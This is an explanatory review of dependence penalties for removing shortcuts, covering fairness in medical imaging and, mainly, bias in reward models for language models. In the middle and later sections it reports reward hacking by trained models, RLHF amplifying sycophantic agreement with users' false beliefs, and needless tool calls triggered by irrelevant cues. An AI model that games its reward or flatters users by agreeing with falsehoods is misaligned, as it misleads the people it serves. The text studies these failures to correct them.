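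Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing among models with a satisfactory AUC, across 42 combinations of external dataset, task and demographic attribute. Choosing the model whose representation revealed least about the attribute led to smaller fairness gaps on the external datasets than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the Boston data. Among the training methods, the ordinary adversary had the smallest average gap on the external datasets.

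This is the best evidence that removing demographic information helps a medical model transfer fairly, but it has limits. The 42 combinations share models and datasets, so they are not independent. The paper's p-value for the comparison of selection rules, about 10⁻⁹³, is too small to come from a rank test on 42 pairs, so the test probably counted the 1,000 resamples of the data as separate observations. The result also concerns gaps in error rates, which can shrink through levelling down, although the minimum AUC guards against large overall losses.

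*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) argues against enforcing independence in medical imaging on the grounds that it is likely to reduce some aspect of performance in all groups without guaranteeing that similar patients receive similar treatment. It also argues that encoding a patient's group is not unfair in itself and can help a model avoid biases in how people have defined diseases. These arguments are consistent with the results of Yang and colleagues, who show that less encoding went with smaller gaps on average but do not show that it guarantees fair treatment.

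A study of heart recordings supports the concern about lost information. In *Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate cardiac abnormality detection* (2026), adversarial removal of demographic information was the least accurate of the fairness methods, with an F1 score of 0.8134. F1 combines the share of abnormalities a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The researchers attribute this to the loss of useful physiological signals, since normal heart recordings differ with age and sex. However, they were promoting a rival method that gives the model demographic information, and unstable adversarial training could also explain the result.

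## Can dependence penalties correct language models and reward models?

Dependence penalties can make a reward model, the model that scores a language model's answers during training, less sensitive to a chosen attribute such as length. The evidence comes from models with at most 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Text also causes three difficulties that bird photographs do not: longer answers sometimes deserve a higher reward, many shortcuts aren't labeled in the data, and a language model trained on the corrected reward may find another shortcut.

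### How a reward model learns a shortcut

Developers can't write a formula for a good answer, so they ask annotators to compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to give a score r(q, t) to answer t to prompt q. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that annotators choose t₁ over t₂ with probability

σ(r(q, t₁) − r(q, t₂)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

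Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(q, t⁺) − r(q, t⁻)), where t⁺ is the chosen answer and t⁻ the rejected one. This is the cross-entropy loss from the earlier margin example, applied to the difference between the two scores. The label is the annotator's choice, so any property that tends to differ between chosen and rejected answers can become a shortcut.

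Length is the best-studied case. *ODIN* (2024) introduced an early method for removing length bias. In its test data, annotators chose the longer answer in 66% of pairs. An ordinary reward model ranked 86.8% of those pairs correctly, but only 39.3% of the pairs in which annotators chose the shorter answer.

Agreement with the user can also mislead a reward model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an earlier finding that annotators are more likely to choose answers that match the user's views. Formatting can have the same effect. *SteerRM* (2026) cites a benchmark that controls for style, where many reward models rank answers little better than chance on the hard setting.

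### Why further training amplifies the error

Developers next use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards answers with high reward r. To keep the model from changing too much, they subtract from the reward β times a measure of the model's distance from the original. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

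Suppose a user states a false belief, the original model agrees half the time, and agreeing answers score 1 point higher than corrections. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(1/β). With β = 1, the new model agrees 73% of the time, as often as annotators would choose the agreeing answer. With β = 0.2, it agrees 99% of the time, so training has amplified a moderate bias in the annotators' choices.

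Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general result that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with exp(r/β) among the original model's answers. Under weak training, this condition holds when agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Under strong training, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough to meet it. The effect is small if the original model almost never agrees with the false belief. Sampling several answers and choosing the one with the highest reward amplifies a bias in a similar way.

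Their remedy subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers (1 point in the example) to keep agreement from rising above its original rate. It requires a way to detect agreement, and it does not reduce the original model's tendency to agree.

### Separating length from quality

ODIN's reward model has two final layers on one shared representation. One produces a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. Their sum enters the usual loss on annotators' choices, and training adds

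|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

where ρ is the ordinary correlation within a batch. The first term penalises a quality score that rises or falls with length, and the second rewards a length score that follows it. Another term pushes the two layers' weight vectors to be perpendicular. Since all-zero weights would also satisfy these conditions, the method fixes the scale of the weights. Reinforcement learning then uses only r_Q.

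This is a marginal penalty on the prediction, and it measures only linear dependence, but rank correlation also fell, from 0.422 to 0.008. Overall accuracy in predicting annotators' choices fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%. The last column below follows from the other figures and the 66% share of pairs in which annotators chose the longer answer.

| Reward model | Correct, longer answer chosen | Correct, shorter answer chosen | Longer answer ranked first |
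|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | 78% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% | 73% |

ODIN therefore still ranked the longer answer first more often than annotators did, although its scores were almost uncorrelated with length. A likely reason is that the penalty pools answers to different prompts, while annotators compare answers to the same prompt. Scores can be uncorrelated with length across the whole batch and still rise with length among the answers to each prompt.

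Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a similar discrepancy when they tested a published length correction on five reward models. On one benchmark, the correction cut the average strength of the pooled correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now gave lower rewards to longer answers, and in three of them this reversed dependence was stronger than the original. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also reports overcorrection in reward models that developers had already trained to have no length bias.

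ODIN improved the language models trained with it. GPT-4 rated their answers of at least 210 tokens (words or parts of words) higher than answers of the same length from models trained with an ordinary reward and a direct penalty for length. Eight student raters also preferred ODIN's answers in comparisons matched for length.

### An MMD penalty on rewards

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, extended the idea to other attributes. They divide answers into M groups by the value of the attribute and minimise

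−E log σ(r(q, t⁺) − r(q, t⁻)) + λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

where P_m is the distribution of rewards in group m and the sum runs over all pairs of groups. The marginal version compares all answers, while the conditional version compares chosen answers with chosen ones and rejected answers with rejected ones.

The researchers divided answers into 10, 20 or 30 groups by length. With 30 groups, a batch of 128 comparisons (256 answers) has fewer than nine answers per group on average, and the conditional version splits each group further. Distance correlation or HSIC could use length directly, without groups.

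Researchers trained 60 language models with different dependence penalties and settings, and another 56 with an ordinary reward model and various length penalties. For answers of a given length, the first group generally won more comparisons against the starting model than the second. Stronger dependence penalties led the reward model to rank shorter answers higher.

To test agreement with the user, Wang and colleagues built an artificial shortcut. Each prompt included the user's tentative answer, which was always correct. They put "Yes, you are right." before the chosen answer 80% of the time and before the rejected one otherwise. After reinforcement learning, they sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the marginal penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one.

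That measure exaggerates the change because a single answer without the phrase removes a prompt from the count. If every answer had the same chance of containing the phrase, 19.78% would mean that about 97% of answers contained it. The test also uses a stock phrase attached to true statements, so it provides little evidence about agreement with false ones.

A third experiment treated sentiment classification as a choice between the answers "positive" and "negative". In the training data, every positive review was linked to one topic, such as food. The table gives accuracy on test reviews that mention a topic, then the average size of the bias the topic causes, where zero is best. Each figure is an average over three topics.

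| Reviews | Ordinary reward | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70% / 13.9 | 98% / 3.8 | 99% / 0.6 |
| IMDB | 74% / 18.2 | 88% / 11.7 | 58% / 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | 67% / 9.9 | 65% / 2.3 | 82% / 1.8 |

The conditional penalty always left the least bias, but its low bias on IMDB means little because its accuracy there was barely above chance.

For group bias, Wang and colleagues took 35,567 examples that mention demographic terms and formed 60 groups from four age bands, three gender categories and five racial categories. They tested the resulting language models on yes-or-no decisions, such as who should have priority for a kidney transplant. One set of questions stated age, race and gender, while the other stated age and suggested race and gender through a name. Scores closer to zero mean these attributes had less effect on the decision.

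| Model | All attributes stated | Race and gender from names |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.007 | 0.334 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.018 | 0.224 |
| Marginal penalty | 0.009 | 0.107 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.158 |

Most of the improvement in the last column is in the age score, and those questions state age outright. The age score fell from 0.261 with the ordinary reward model to 0.036 with the marginal penalty and 0.060 with the conditional one. The gender score fell from 0.181 to 0.070 with the marginal penalty but rose to 0.264 with the conditional one. The penalties reduced overall bias in this test, but neither version was consistently better across the experiments.

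Sixty groups also mean 1,770 pairs to compare. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) builds fairness constraints into reward-model training without comparing every pair.

### When length deserves reward

The background of a photograph doesn't affect whether a bird is a waterbird, but a longer answer can be better because it is more complete. Suppose 60% of long answers and 30% of short ones are complete, and an ideal reward is 1 for a complete answer and 0 for an incomplete one. This reward doesn't depend directly on length, but it averages 0.6 for long answers and 0.3 for short ones. A marginal MMD penalty with a linear kernel would be (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09, and the model could remove it only by undervaluing completeness or lowering the scores of long answers.

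Wang and colleagues rule this out by assuming, in their causal diagram, that the part of an answer unaffected by length is independent of length. The conditional penalty reduces the conflict, because chosen answers are more often complete whatever their length, but may not eliminate it. The direction of the bias also depends on the data. In tests on mathematical reasoning, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models gave longer answers much lower scores. Its model, which separates causal from non-causal features, gave almost the same average score at every length.

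Removing a shortcut from the reward can also change other behaviour. Lamparth and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on the reward minus a fixed penalty for each token. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became less reliable for predicting whether an answer was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

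Lamparth and colleagues argue that the length penalty discouraged cautious wording, which takes extra words, and so pushed the model towards confidence instead of length. Shorter answers may also have lost content that helped the model reach the right answer. The experiment penalised every extra word directly and did not test a dependence penalty, but a dependence penalty could also push the model from length towards another trait.

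An ordinary reward-model benchmark would not reveal this, because it uses fixed answers, while reinforcement learning produces new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on fixed answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere. None of the 30 published studies they reviewed reported enough evidence to make that distinction. They recommend generating answers with the corrected reward and measuring at least correctness, length, confidence and agreement.

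### Training on rewritten answers

A dependence penalty can target an answer's length, which a program can count, or its agreement with the user, which a second language model can judge. It cannot cover every turn of phrase that might sway a reward model, because nobody can list them all. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from the core features. Its method, CROME, uses a language model to name qualities that matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy, and to rewrite an answer so that one of them gets better or worse. The better version becomes the chosen answer in a new training pair.

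Rewriting an answer may also change its length or tone. CROME therefore places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties, since neither is now useful. The loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two rewards. It is lowest at d = 0 and grows roughly as d²/8 for small differences, so a tie acts as a penalty on unequal rewards without anyone naming the attribute that caused them. A reward model might, however, learn to recognise irrelevant answers and go on using length to rank relevant ones.

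The researchers compared CROME with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs. With a 9-billion-parameter model that compares two answers directly, accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench was 81.2% for the ordinary version, 82.5% for RRM and 87.8% for CROME. CROME also did better than the others on 21 of 23 kinds of edit that leave an answer's meaning unchanged, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. This suggests that the model learns more from the tie pairs than how to recognise irrelevance. But with a Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size, CROME scored 65.8% on the difficult chat questions, against 69.2% for RRM.

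These comparisons do not include an MMD penalty, so they do not show which approach is better. CROME also depends on a language model to choose the qualities and write the answers, and the reward model may learn that model's mistakes. Replacing the original rewriting model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the open model Gemma-3-27B reduced CROME's RewardBench accuracy to 85.2%, still the highest of the three.

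Later work tries to choose the training pairs more carefully. *DynaCF* (2026) edits surface cues with fixed rules and uses the results to reweight training examples. For developers who can use only a limited number of ties, *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) picks the ones expected to reduce dependence on spurious features the most.

### Comparing answers to matched prompts

A penalty can also be applied during reinforcement learning. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. They labelled each pair by whether that difference should affect the answer, because some medical questions need different answers for men and women. The penalties apply only to pairs where the answer should be the same.

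One of their penalties is ½(μ − μ′)², where μ and μ′ are the average rewards of the answers to the two prompts. This is half the squared MMD with a linear kernel. The penalty has a flaw specific to reward models. Bradley–Terry training uses only the differences between the rewards of answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 points to every answer to that prompt would not change the loss. The average rewards under two prompts may therefore differ, making the penalty positive, even when the answers are equally good.

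To solve this, the team swaps the demographic words in the answers to one prompt and scores both sets of answers under the other prompt. The team then repeats this in the opposite direction, so any constant specific to a prompt cancels out.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the 4-billion-parameter model more helpful but increased demographic differences. It also scored lowest on all four of the team's measures for open-ended answers, which covered substance, assumed ability, tone and unnecessary comments about identity. Part of the bias came from the reward model, which gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person. The penalty with swapped words had the best open-ended scores. Every penalty slowed but did not prevent the growth of bias.

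The study also shows why multiple-choice tests are not enough. A stricter penalty, which pushes the model to give each next word the same probability under both prompts, did well on such tests. But in open-ended answers, the model still inserted short demographic phrases, and its answers to the two prompts became less alike as they grew longer.

### Tool calls triggered by a formatting cue

A shortcut can affect what a language model does before it answers. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, where search is useful, and 500 maths problems, where Python is useful. In each run, the team added one irrelevant cue to all the factual questions but none of the maths problems. The reward depended only on the final answer.

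The team then gave the model maths problems with and without the cue. The table shows how often it searched the web, first with the cue and then without. The training problems came from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a separate set of school-level problems.

| Cue | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
| Made-up web-index label | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
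| "Reference" label | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |

Someone who measured only accuracy could miss this behaviour. On DeepMath, the model searched far more often with the web-index label than without it, but its accuracy was similar (53.4% with the label and 54.0% without).

When the team instead added programming cues to the maths problems, they caused little extra use of Python on factual questions. The researchers attribute the difference to competence, because the model's accuracy improved on the factual questions during training but barely changed on the maths problems. This explanation fits the results, but search and Python also differ in other ways. The cue's meaning also mattered, since programming cues attached to the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points.

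The effect also depended on the strength of the correlation. For the answer-tag cue on DeepMath, searches increased by 21.7 points when the cue matched the task in every training example, by 11.7 points when it matched in 80% of them, and not at all when it matched in 70%. The team trained only one model for each condition, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

Their remedy changes the reward so that it deducts 0.5 points for each tool call that another language model judges unnecessary. A correct final answer earns 1 point. Searches on maths problems then fell to 0.3% or less, and accuracy did not fall. Those tests cover only problems that need no search, so they do not show whether the model would also skip useful searches.

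Yang and colleagues did not test a dependence penalty. Their main experiment lacks overlap, so a conditional penalty would have nothing to compare. A conditional penalty could be used if the correlation were 90%, but only if the developer had already identified the cue and had a record of where it appeared, which the judge does not need.
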